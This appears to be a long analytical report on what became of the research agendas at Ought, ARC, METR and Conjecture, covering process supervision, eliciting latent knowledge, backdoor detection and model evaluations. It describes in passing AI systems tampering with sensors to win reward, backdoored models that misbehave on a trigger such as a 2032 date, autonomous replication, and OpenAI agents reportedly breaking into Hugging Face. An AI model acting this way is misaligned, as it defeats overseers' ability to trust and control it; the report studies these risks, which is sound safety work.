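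The safety argument for process supervision is that developers can only reward results that look good, which aren't always good. More capable systems will be better at finding results that only look good. If tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easiest way to get a high score, a system will eventually do it. Process supervision removes the final score as a target and leaves less hidden computation in which a system could pursue its own plan.

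Ought also conceded that developers can almost always improve a system on any one measure by training all of it together, and that systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. Developers would therefore use process supervision only if it could compete. The main safety argument for Elicit became that it could show this. In *My notes for managees at Ought*, Stuhlmüller, writing as stuhlmueller, called Elicit "our bet on the compositional approach".

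### The team's case for a product

By August 2022 Ought had ten people, and about 10,000 people used Elicit each month. In the online question session that month, someone asked why the team did not work directly on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Ought replied that its early experiments had suffered because they were not designed for a particular use. Choosing a task, whether essays, SAT questions or film reviews, had been about as hard as designing the method. When an experiment failed, the researchers could not tell whether the method or the task was at fault. With a product that had real users, they could see which tasks mattered and get feedback faster. They also hoped to offer a safer design that other developers would adopt out of self-interest.

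The team did not think this reasoning applied to every safety group. Elicit suited Ought unusually well because Ought's agenda was about steps that people endorse, and Elicit's users cared about good reasoning. The reply contrasted this with eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), ARC's problem of getting a model to report what it knows: "If we were working on ELK I doubt we'd be working on a product."

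The team named two risks. One was that users and researchers might need different things. Customers might have no use for an impressive research result, and researchers might learn nothing about alignment from building the features customers wanted. The best solution to a product problem might be a bigger model. The team thought combining research with a product had been beneficial so far but could easily imagine it harming other groups, and expected good choices to be harder "if we were a for-profit". The other risk was that the team might break tasks into steps where this did not help, because it was their favourite method.

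This is useful evidence because the team wrote it more than a year before the split. But it defends a decision already made, and some of it is hard to test. The complaint about the early experiments is plausible, though, since it matches the difficulties that the 2018 and 2020 reports describe.

### *Iterated Decomposition*

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a paper by seven members of the team, is the best evidence that the product and the research were one programme. The team tried to improve the way Elicit answered questions about scientific papers. The existing version picked the most relevant paragraph and had a language model answer from it. The team ran this version on papers for which they already had correct answers, looked for the step that had failed, divided or rewrote that step, and tried again. They also released a free tool that displays the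 inputs and outputs of every step in such a program.

They tested the method in three case studies, using papers that they had set aside for the purpose:

| Task | Elicit's existing method | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a medical trial used a placebo | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments in a paper | 40% | 70% |
| List the groups in each trial | 55% | 86% |
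| Report how well participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These are large gains, though some of the tests were small (20 trials for describing the placebo). It's less clear that the gains came from human-like reasoning. For the placebo question, the team wrote a procedure based on their own thinking, which listed the groups in the trial and then asked whether one of them received a placebo. This procedure improved the results very little. Nearly all the improvement came from asking the question about every paragraph and combining the answers. A keyword search for terms such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the same question, although it described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time.

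The most important detail for the founding agenda is who supervised. In the 2019 experiment, a judge who could not know the answer faced an expert who was trying to deceive. In *Iterated Decomposition*, the supervisor was the programmer, no part of the system was trying to deceive anyone, and the team wrote that "we always have access to the correct answer". The team was improving a program, which is a necessary part of making process supervision competitive, but did not test whether process supervision can keep a more capable system honest.

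Reppert and colleagues still presented the work as safety research. They expected that without better tools, outcome-based training would "eventually crush" process supervision on performance, and that the alignment problems would follow. They hoped that AI would eventually automate their method. So eight months before the split, people at Ought were still working on a safety research question and producing new results, although the question was narrower than the one Ought had asked in 2019.

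### The sale

In September 2023 Elicit became an independent public benefit corporation, with most of Ought's staff. According to Ought's announcement, the decision to sell Ought's intellectual property to the new company was made by three directors: AI researcher Owain Evans, ARC founder Paul Christiano, and researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. They had no conflicts of interest in the new company, took advice from nonprofit lawyers, and obtained an independent valuation. In return Ought received shares in Elicit, which also raised $9 million from investors.

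The directors gave two reasons for the sale. It would let Elicit raise money and grow, which they considered the best way to pursue Ought's mission, and the shares made it a prudent deal for Ought even in purely financial terms. They expected Ought's own operations to be "minimal for the next few years", though Ought might resume activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors. They did not name a leader, a budget or a next question for the research in the meantime.

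These were careful arrangements for a sale to insiders. Cotton-Barratt had joined the board in May 2023, and Evans replaced Stuhlmüller as chief executive in August, according to ProPublica. But Stuhlmüller was the sole member who elected Ought's directors, and according to the tax return that Siviq reproduces, he also had the exclusive right to vote on any sale of substantially all its assets. Unless Ought changed this between February and September 2023, Stuhlmüller, who went on to run the buyer, still had formal power over the seller after he left its board.

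The safeguards protected the charity's assets but did not oblige anyone to continue its research. A valuation helps to ensure that a charity gets a fair price, and disinterested directors help to ensure that nobody enriches themselves at its expense.

### People and money after the split

Ought's accounts show the change. Figures through the year ending February 2024 are from ProPublica, and those for the last year are from Siviq.

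| Year to February | Main activity | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Experiments with people | $4.75 million | $1.18 million | $3.84 million |
| 2021 | Elicit for forecasters | $1.78 million | $1.17 million | $4.43 million |
| 2022 | Elicit for literature reviews | $0.80 million | $1.56 million | $3.77 million |
| 2023 | Elicit and *Iterated Decomposition* | $5.06 million | $3.12 million | $5.71 million |
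| 2024 | Elicit until the split | $2.16 million | $2.41 million | $1.96 million |
| 2025 | Almost none | $8.19 million | $0.04 million | $10.10 million |

Elicit already accounted for much of Ought's spending before the split. Spending doubled in the year to February 2023, and $1.13 million of it, more than a third, went on information technology. Ought's reserves at the end of that year would have covered less than two more years at the same rate, so the directors had a real financial problem. If Ought had kept Elicit, it would have needed much larger donations or income from users, or it would have had to shrink.

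Donors were still supporting the research at that point. In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, announced a $358,000 grant to Ought. The grant summary mentioned both Elicit and Ought's research advocating process supervision, but the money was for general support, not for the research alone.

In the year of the split, Ought's net assets fell by $3.75 million, but its operating loss was only $250,000. The other $3.5 million most likely left as part of the separation. The following year's $8.2 million in revenue is unlikely to have come from donations, because Ought was doing almost nothing. Elicit announced a new investment round on 26 February 2025, two days before Ought's financial year ended, so the revenue could be a gain on Ought's shares. Whether Ought holds cash or shares matters because $10.1 million in cash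 would pay for a team of its 2023 size for about three years, while Ought would have to sell shares in a private company before it could use them for salaries.

Ought's staff moved to Elicit with the product. *Iterated Decomposition* had seven authors, and six of them appear among the best-paid staff on ProPublica's record for the year to February 2024, the last year in which Ought had a real payroll. The next year, Ought's total spending was less than half of what it had paid any one of those six. By the most direct test, the number of people working on it, the founding agenda did not survive at Ought.

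Evans and his fellow directors were legally free to start again, with or without Elicit's profits, but they had no staff and said they were waiting for Elicit to succeed.

### Did the agenda move into Elicit?

Elicit had about 200,000 monthly users when it split from Ought, twenty times as many as a year earlier. In February 2025 it reported more than 400,000 and raised $22 million at a valuation of $100 million. The people who developed Ought's methods now had far more funding than Ought ever had.

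Ought's research agenda arguably moved to Elicit along with the staff, the software and the intellectual property. Elicit's product still divides research into steps. According to UBC Wiki, where University of British Columbia librarians describe such tools, Elicit's system for systematic reviews has stages for search, screening, data extraction and a draft report. Elicit suggests screening criteria and supplies supporting quotations from the papers. A user can question each stage separately, much as a reader of the worked example can check paragraph 41.

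Part of Ought's original purpose also carried over to Elicit unchanged. Ought had argued that AI was getting better at persuading people and holding their attention than at helping them think about long-term questions, and that this imbalance was dangerous. Elicit, which helps hundreds of thousands of researchers find and weigh evidence, is a reasonable response. In 2025 Elicit still described its mission as using AI to "radically increase good reasoning in the world", and warned that AI could reshape the global economy as early as 2027.

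In its alignment research, Ought wanted to know whether people can control a system more capable than themselves by supervising its steps, and whether a system built this way can compete with one trained only on outcomes. Good sales would not establish either. A supporting quotation lets a user check an answer but doesn't show how the model arrived at it, and a model trained only on outcomes can supply quotations too. Elicit could therefore replace its separate steps with one large model, keep the quotations, and look much the same to its customers.

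Elicit also had a commercial reason to use a single large model whenever it gave better answers. The team had described this conflict in 2022, when it thought being a nonprofit helped it choose well. If one large model beat a careful sequence of steps, a research group would have an important negative result to publish, while a company would mainly have a reason to change its product.

Elicit's announcement of the split supports the same conclusion. Elicit said it would spend the $9 million on developing the product and expanding the team, and it was hiring product managers and software engineers. The word "alignment" appeared only in a description of the investors' expertise. This omission is significant because Ought had publicly presented Elicit as an alignment project only a year earlier. Still, a fundraising announcement is not a research plan, and the founders may have cared about alignment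 as much as before.

On balance, Elicit seems to have kept the method and much of the broader mission but stopped treating the alignment question as something it had to answer. Overturning this view would take fairly specific evidence, such as a research team at Elicit with its own budget, or published comparisons between process and outcome supervision on tasks where the supervisor doesn't know the answer.

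The split was probably not the main reason Ought's original research ended. Ought had stopped its experiments with deceptive experts almost four years earlier, when it was still a single nonprofit with $3.8 million in the bank and no investors. *Iterated Decomposition* had also already shifted the question from how to control a stronger system to how to improve a useful one. The sale did remove the organization that could most easily have returned to the original problem, along with the staff who knew how. But if Ought had not sold Elicit, the same people would probably have kept building it with less money.

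Dropping the experiments was also not clearly a mistake. Their results were weak, and by 2023 language models could do the small steps that Ought had once needed people for. But Ought never published a finding that factored cognition did not work. The 2020 report ended with a list of improvements to try, including the deeper arguments that would have tested the central idea.

### Step-by-step supervision elsewhere

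Some of the agenda continued in other organizations. Jonathan Uesato, a DeepMind researcher who had commented on a draft of Ought's 2022 essay, worked with colleagues to compare process and outcome supervision directly on mathematical word problems. According to Reppert and colleagues, feedback on the process made the reasoning steps more correct and easier to interpret but required more human labelling. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* describes a similar comparison on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, in which process supervision did significantly better even when judged only by final answers. This was encouraging for Ought's hope that the safer method could also be competitive, at least in mathematics, where a step is usually right or wrong.

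Ought can take only part of the credit for process-based supervision. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, cited Ought's essay when he wrote about the idea but said he got it mainly from Christiano. A later update to the post adds that the idea is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Under MONA, an overseer rewards an AI system for steps that look sensible in advance, regardless of their results.

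These versions also leave out much of what was distinctive about factored cognition. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* explains that Karnofsky's version is a modest attempt to avoid accidentally rewarding dangerous behaviour. It relies on different assumptions from Ought's. In OpenAI's experiment, a single model wrote the whole solution, and the feedback applied to each step. Ought had wanted to divide the work among separate parts, none of which could see enough of the problem to carry out a plan of its own.

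## Did ARC's theoretical research survive the departure of METR?

Ought's staff left with its new product, but the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) stayed with the original research when METR, the newer activity, left. Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit in 2021. That December, ARC's *ARC is hiring!* described its founding agenda as theoretical research on alignment methods that would keep working however far developers scaled up machine learning and however the resulting models worked inside. ARC then had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu, and hoped to hire one or two more.

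### From hidden knowledge to heuristic arguments

ARC's first technical report was on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report the information it has. A visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), gives the example of a model that predicts camera footage to help prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict that the footage will look fine, even though it contains information that the footage no longer matches reality.

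Rewarding the model for correct answers about the vault has the same weakness as outcome supervision, since people can reward only what looks correct to them. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that a model can then get as much reward by working out what a person would believe as by telling the truth. The two strategies give different answers only when people are mistaken.

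ARC hoped to tell the strategies apart by their causes. Suppose researchers could explain that the model usually predicts normal footage because the vault is usually undisturbed. After the burglar tampers with the camera, the model still predicts normal footage, but for a different reason, and a program could flag the difference. ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*. It requires explanations of a network's behaviour that a computer can use, and networks are too complicated for anyone to write these as mathematical proofs.

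In 2022, Christiano and colleagues proposed an alternative, the *heuristic argument*, in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. A heuristic argument uses a system's structure to estimate how it will behave, without a proof and without running the system on many examples. The method is to assume that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then revise the estimate. Mathematicians reason this way informally when they guess how often a pattern should occur among the prime numbers.

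The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. A program labels an AI system's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring each condition separately takes roughly three million test runs in all. Waiting for a catastrophe without knowing this structure would take about 10¹⁸ runs, which is impractical.

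The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they have the same cause and always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. Most of ARC's problem is therefore to find the connections inside a network and describe them in a form an algorithm can use. ARC doesn't expect people to understand these descriptions, which could be as large as the network.

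### An evaluation team inside a theory group

The evaluation team, ARC Evals, began in 2022 under Beth Barnes. According to Giving What We Can's *ARC Evals*, it assessed whether the most advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks to civilization, to give people some warning. Its staff tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for *autonomous replication*, a model's ability to acquire money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and keep running without human help. They judged that neither model could do this.

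The tests were less formal than many outsiders assumed. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the team later asked people not to say it had "audited" either model. The tests were informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, so the team had no right to share its findings with outsiders. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect whether the companies released the models, and the team lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

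In September 2023 ARC Evals announced that it planned to leave ARC in the coming months. By December it was a separate nonprofit named METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR gave as its reason that its "incubation period" at ARC was ending, and its profile page *Paul Christiano* also describes METR as a project that ARC incubated. The word suggests that both sides had expected a separation, and it doesn't imply a quarrel or any worry that evaluations were crowding out theory. But it is also a convenient way to describe a split afterwards, so it can't establish what the leaders intended in 2022.

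The two teams needed different people. METR advertised for machine learning engineers, while ARC, according to its hiring page, looks mainly for a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science and considers machine learning experience a bonus. After the split, Christiano served on METR's board and advised its staff, but he is no longer affiliated with it.

### Who stayed, who pays and who decides

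Within months of the split, ARC lost the full attention of its founder, Christiano, who moved from theory to work much like METR's. In 2024 he joined the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, as head of AI safety. According to the OpenAI Foundation, his work there and at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), included evaluating advanced AI models.

Jacob Hilton, a mathematician who had also worked at OpenAI, led ARC while Christiano was away. Christiano returned as executive director in the second half of 2026, and Hilton stayed as vice president of research. ARC now lists five full-time researchers (Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer) and one person in operations. Of them, only Christiano was there in December 2021. The agenda outlasted almost everyone who started on it because ARC kept recruiting, mostly from visiting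 researchers whose appointments typically last ten weeks.

Less is known publicly about ARC's funding. The EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* page records a little over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022. More recently, the UK government's AI Security Institute has supported ARC's research through its Alignment Project. In 2026 ARC could also offer at least $100,000 in prizes for improvements to its methods, according to its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. These sums are small compared with the budget of an organization that employs dozens of engineers, but a few theorists need little money beyond their salaries.

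The theoretical agenda's position within ARC is about as secure as it could be. No product manager or head of evaluations can move Christiano's researchers to other work. He is ARC's executive director and president, and he sits on its three-person board with Buck Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin.

Christiano may not stay focused on ARC's research. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he wrote that it would be his main focus for the next six months, and that he might later do more advising of governments and AI developers again. He still works one day a week at CAISI, and in September he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. Someone who believes that will often have good reason to leave a long theoretical project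 for more urgent work.

### What the theorists have shown

Much of ARC's work since the split concerns models that behave well until something rare happens. In a 2024 paper, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied backdoors, where an attacker secretly changes a model so that it misbehaves on one particular input, and a defender has to recognize that input when it arrives. They proved that a defender can do this efficiently for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. They also proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size.

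Another paper from 2024 was about what makes a heuristic estimate reasonable. Its central idea was that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it could correct any error it predicted.

A third line of work tried to estimate the probability of very rare outputs from small language models. Hilton's motivating example was a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. According to *Low probability estimation*, a summary of this research, methods that used the models' internals did better than simple random sampling, but the most sophisticated black-box methods did better still. This was disappointing for ARC, whose whole approach depends on using models' internals, and the team went back to simpler networks.

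In 2025 ARC adopted a more specific goal, the *matching sampling principle*. This is the conjecture that, for any kind of network, some algorithm can use the network's structure and a suitable explanation of that structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same computing time. The algorithm must also be *mechanistic*, a term that ARC's researchers admit they cannot define exactly. Roughly, it must never rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

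ARC illustrates the rule with a network that has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs and returns 1 on each of the hundred that are tested. Sampling gives an estimated average output of about 1. A mechanistic method that starts with an estimate of 0, and has no explanation for the hundred results, counts those results and leaves its estimate for every other input at 0. Its estimated average is then 100 divided by 2¹⁰⁰, which is almost zero. This estimate, though counterintuitive, makes sense if the network might be behaving well only on the inputs that people test.

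The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next.

A single neuron's average output, for example, can be estimated without samples. Suppose the neuron multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. If the inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve, the sum also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron's average output is then exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.03.

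The next layer is harder, because its inputs are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues therefore track *cumulants*, a series of statistics that starts with averages and covariances and continues with measures of how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm updates the cumulants at each layer, ignores those above a chosen order, and reads off the average at the end. Keeping more cumulants makes the answer more accurate but the calculation slower.

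For a network with *n* neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to achieve a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε², so its advantage grows with the width of the network. The proof applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and a certain class of neurons, when the required error is small enough. They also tested the algorithms on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, and their advantage was greater for rarer events. The researchers also used the estimates to train one network to imitate another.

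But these networks have random weights, so they contain none of the learned structure that makes a trained model useful or dangerous. The methods also break down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which runs ARC's prize contest. ARC is betting that it can solve the random case first and then account for what training changes. The result shows that theorists are still working on the founding agenda and can now measure their progress, which ARC says it had no good way of doing before 2025.

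### Doubts inside and outside ARC

ARC's own researchers have openly described the gaps. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Winer describes a plan for software that would monitor a model during training, record each new piece of structure, use these records to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. The random-network result helps with the estimate. For the step that identifies structure, Winer writes that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

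Part of this plan answers an objection from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a model's weights were scrambled as thoroughly, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the structure form during training, before it can be obscured.

ARC's theorists have mostly stopped working directly on their founding problem, eliciting latent knowledge, and are working on a tool that might one day make it solvable. ARC had intended to solve the problem through mechanistic anomaly detection, but nobody has yet turned that approach into a precise mathematical conjecture, and Winer describes it as mostly "on the back burner". Winer also reports that ARC has recently spent little time on how to handle real data, or on what it would want an AI system to be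 aligned to.

The difficulty of making ELK concrete explains this change better than METR's departure does, since ARC published its first long paper on heuristic arguments about a year before METR left. The visitor who described the bank example found ELK philosophically sensible but had trouble imagining experiments on current models.

In 2025, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi published a longer critique, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. One difficulty in the discussion is how a search for explanations would determine when to replace thousands of separate facts with a general theory. A defender of the agenda replied that the same objection seems to apply to ordinary training. Nobody tells a language model to derive a general idea of gravity from sentences about falling apples and pears, yet training produces something like one. The analogy makes ARC's goal seem less impossible but doesn't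 provide a method. ARC introduced Matolcsi's posts on its own website, so donors and potential recruits could easily find them.

Christiano's defence depends on two assumptions. The first, which he thinks is very likely true, is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, as most mathematicians and physicists assume in their own fields. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so a computer could search for both together. He estimates a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there's a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

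In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked what success would look like for a chess program. Christiano replied that ARC should be able to predict how often the program would win from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. He also conceded that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. ARC studies a collection of these called AlgZoo, which includes a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest number in a list.

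ARC's theoretical agenda is still active by the usual measures, but it may not be close to working. Its leader has at least said what failure would look like and roughly when it might become clear, which Ought never did for factored cognition.

### METR's own path

METR began with a narrower task than ARC and has since widened it. The early tests of autonomous replication had a yes-or-no answer, so while the answer was no, researchers could learn little from them about how soon it might change.

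METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon* of an AI model. Its staff time skilled people on a range of computer tasks and give the same tasks to the model. If the model completes half of the tasks that take a person one hour, its time horizon is one hour. In 2025 METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models could reach 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

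METR also studied software developers, because benchmark scores don't measure how much a tool helps at work. In a randomized trial published in 2025, experienced open-source programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them faster. The models in that trial are now far out of date, but the study showed that METR would publish a result that was awkward for AI companies and for people who expected rapid progress, including some of its own supporters.

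More recently METR has turned to studying whether companies can control their models. Its staff tested Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In October 2026 METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had claimed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

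This is a large change from checking whether GPT-4 could copy itself, but it follows from the original purpose, because a warning about dangerous capabilities is of limited use if nobody knows whether the safeguards work. METR also describes the change openly on its website, so it doesn't fit the definition of mission drift. METR's role has shifted, though. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, its top priority was to develop the science of evaluation, and whether it would carry out evaluations for others depended on what governments and companies wanted, but two years later it was publicly judging one company's safety claims.

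### Is METR independent of the companies?

Critics doubt that METR can judge AI companies impartially when it needs their cooperation. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Most of its income comes from a wide range of foundations and individuals, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

The rules have gaps, though. Companies give METR large quantities of free tokens, the units they charge for model use, which METR uses for research, engineering and evaluations. The published ban on donations lists employees but not shareholders. One donor, Schmidt Sciences, is the philanthropy of Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and METR has assessed Google DeepMind's models. None of this shows that a donor has influenced a finding, and METR has so many donors that it could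 probably afford to lose one.

Access is the more serious problem. METR can replace a donor, but only Anthropic can let it inspect Anthropic's monitoring. A company that dislikes a review can offer less access next time without giving a reason. METR also helped invent the framework many companies now use to manage these risks, in which a developer adds safeguards as its models become more capable, so it has some stake in that framework's reputation.

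The October review is good evidence against the strongest version of the criticism. METR had seen material that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and reported that this material made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. In 2023 METR's non-disclosure agreements would have prevented it from reporting such a finding. Still, readers could not examine the withheld examples, and Anthropic had agreed to the review. Companies that never agree to one may need it most. METR seems to reach its own conclusions but depend on the companies for what it can examine, and only a law guaranteeing access would change that.

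Leaving ARC also spared METR a much more direct conflict of interest. Christiano, ARC's executive director, now sits on the board of OpenAI, one of the companies METR evaluates, and helps oversee the safety practices that METR investigates. If METR were still a department of ARC, he would be its executive director too. Nobody could have foreseen the appointment in 2023, and he might have declined it if METR had still been part of ARC. Because METR has its own board and leadership, he could accept without damaging its credibility. The appointment takes some of his time but otherwise has little effect on ARC's theorists, because they don't judge OpenAI's models.

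### How much of ARC's survival was due to the split?

The split probably helped the theorists in one important way. When Christiano left for government a few months later, Hilton took over an organization that did only theoretical research. Had ARC not split, its new leader would also have been responsible for a faster-growing team with deadlines set by the release of new models. METR now lists 27 technical staff, not counting its leaders, so ARC's five researchers would make up less than a sixth of the combined technical staff. Barnes might well have become director of the whole organization, and she would have had to divide her attention between the two teams.

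The theorists also had little to lose from the split. The evaluation team had no sales revenue to fund them, and studying random networks requires no special access to the latest models. Few of the mathematicians would have been obvious hires for METR's engineering work. Conditions at Ought were almost the opposite.

But the same facts suggest that theory could have survived without a split. ARC's agenda needed only a few salaries, and donors kept paying them through several years of slow progress. *Competing with sampling* describes progress in 2025 as the fastest since an internship in 2022. An undivided ARC could have kept five theorists on a small part of its budget, provided its director protected them. The closest thing to a test of whether the split protected theory came in 2024, when evaluation work drew Christiano away anyway. The agenda continued then because Hilton was willing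 to lead it and donors still paid for it.

Small size and patient funding therefore seem to explain more of ARC's continuity than the split does. These advantages are also fragile. If two of the five researchers left, or Christiano spent more of his week on OpenAI and the government, ARC would have trouble pursuing even its current, narrower problem, and its separation from METR would not help.

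## What became of Conjecture's research while ControlAI grew?

ARC kept its theorists when its evaluation team left. Conjecture, a London company founded to do alignment research, gave up its research and closed. ControlAI, a campaign group that a former Conjecture staff member founded in 2023, has continued, and Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, now works there. Conjecture had dropped most of its original research before ControlAI began, so the dates don't fit well with the idea that campaigning drew Conjecture's leaders away from research.

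### A company for alignment research

Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022. Leahy and Black had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trained large language models and released them for anyone to use. According to Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, which briefly summarizes Leahy's interviews and essays, he wanted a company partly because a volunteer group could not sustain difficult safety research.

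Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from investors. Leahy's *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* (2022) named several of them, including Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The founders had not yet chosen a product. They thought a company could raise money quickly and still leave them free to expand the research, and that attracting more investors would make it easier to choose ones who supported the mission. They also kept a supermajority of the voting shares and full control of the board, which then had a single seat, so investors could not vote to end the research. They planned to keep this control even if the company went public.

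Conjecture's founding agenda was to study how to align AI systems built with existing methods. Its initial directions included a new way of thinking about language models, as *simulators*, and *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. The company also planned to host independent researchers and run an incubator for new ones.

Conjecture kept its research private by default, because research that makes a model easier to control can also make it more capable. Under a policy it released in July 2022, staff worked in separate groups and might not know what other groups were doing, while Leahy had access to everything. Its publications are therefore a less complete record of its research than Ought's or ARC's are of theirs. The policy also made Leahy hard to replace, since nobody else could see all of the work.

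### The first eight months

The interpretability team worked on *polysemanticity*, the problem that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore can't simply label each neuron with its meaning. The team proposed studying regions called *polytopes* instead. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive. As long as the same set of neurons is switched on, the whole network behaves like one linear formula, and each such set corresponds to one region. The team found that these regions mixed unrelated meanings less than neurons did.

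The work on simulators was more philosophical. A language model can continue a physics lecture or a ghost story, depending on the prompt. Two researchers writing as janus argued that it is misleading to ask what the model itself wants, because it simulates many possible speakers, who may have goals even if the model has none.

Five people took part in the incubator, Refine, which its manager, Adam Shimi, had designed to produce research agendas unlike the existing ones.

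In November 2022, Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) concluded that most of the company's efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". Polytopes had so far been of negligible practical use, because nobody knew how to use them to interpret a network better. The essay on simulators was popular, but experienced researchers did not find it helpful. Refine had introduced its participants to the field but had not produced radically different research agendas, and Conjecture did not plan to run it again.

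This was a demanding standard for eight months of work. ARC's theorists have made slow progress for several years and still can't fully explain the simplest trained networks. Conjecture's leaders expected advanced AI soon and believed they had to move much faster than ordinary science, so they had less reason to wait.

The retrospective also announced that staff would run shorter experiments, publish rougher results and concentrate on a single agenda. A new product team would develop demonstrations under a separate brand, Lemma Labs. Conjecture called this "spinning out", but it described Lemma Labs as its own product arm, so the team was still part of the same company. The team was to use Conjecture's computing infrastructure "without taking resources away from our research agenda".

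Conjecture formed its product team partly to bring in money. Senior staff had spent months seeking funding from the field's usual donors and making their research easier for those donors to follow, which slowed the research. They now thought they should have built products and approached investors earlier. FTX's collapse that same month had removed a large source of donations for AI safety, but Conjecture had already considered the available donations too small for its plans.

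### Cognitive emulation

The single agenda that emerged was *cognitive emulation*, or CoEm. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) explained it by distinguishing control from alignment. People control an AI system if they know what it can and cannot do and it does exactly what they tell it. An aligned system would also want what they want. Leahy thought nobody had a solution to alignment and chose to work on control because it was easier. When Conjecture first published the proposal in February 2023, it described the aim as "predictably boundable systems".

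The method was to break a task into the steps a person would use, build a reliable component for each step, and combine them. Suppose a company wants software to check its suppliers' invoices. A clerk would read the price, find the contract, compare the two, and report any difference. Engineers would build a component for each of these steps, using a specially trained language model for steps that need judgment and ordinary code for the rest. They could test each component separately. The system would be bounded because it had no component for negotiating with suppliers or moving money.

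This approach resembles Ought's factored cognition, and Conjecture adopted it the same year Ought's staff left to build Elicit. But Ought wanted to learn whether people could supervise a system more capable than themselves, while Conjecture wanted to build a useful system whose abilities stayed within limits people understood.

The approach needs extremely reliable components. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task only about 37%. For a hundred-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.99% of the time. Leahy wrote, without giving measurements, that the components would have "perfect accuracy" and that a system that could do a task once could repeat it any number of times without a fault.

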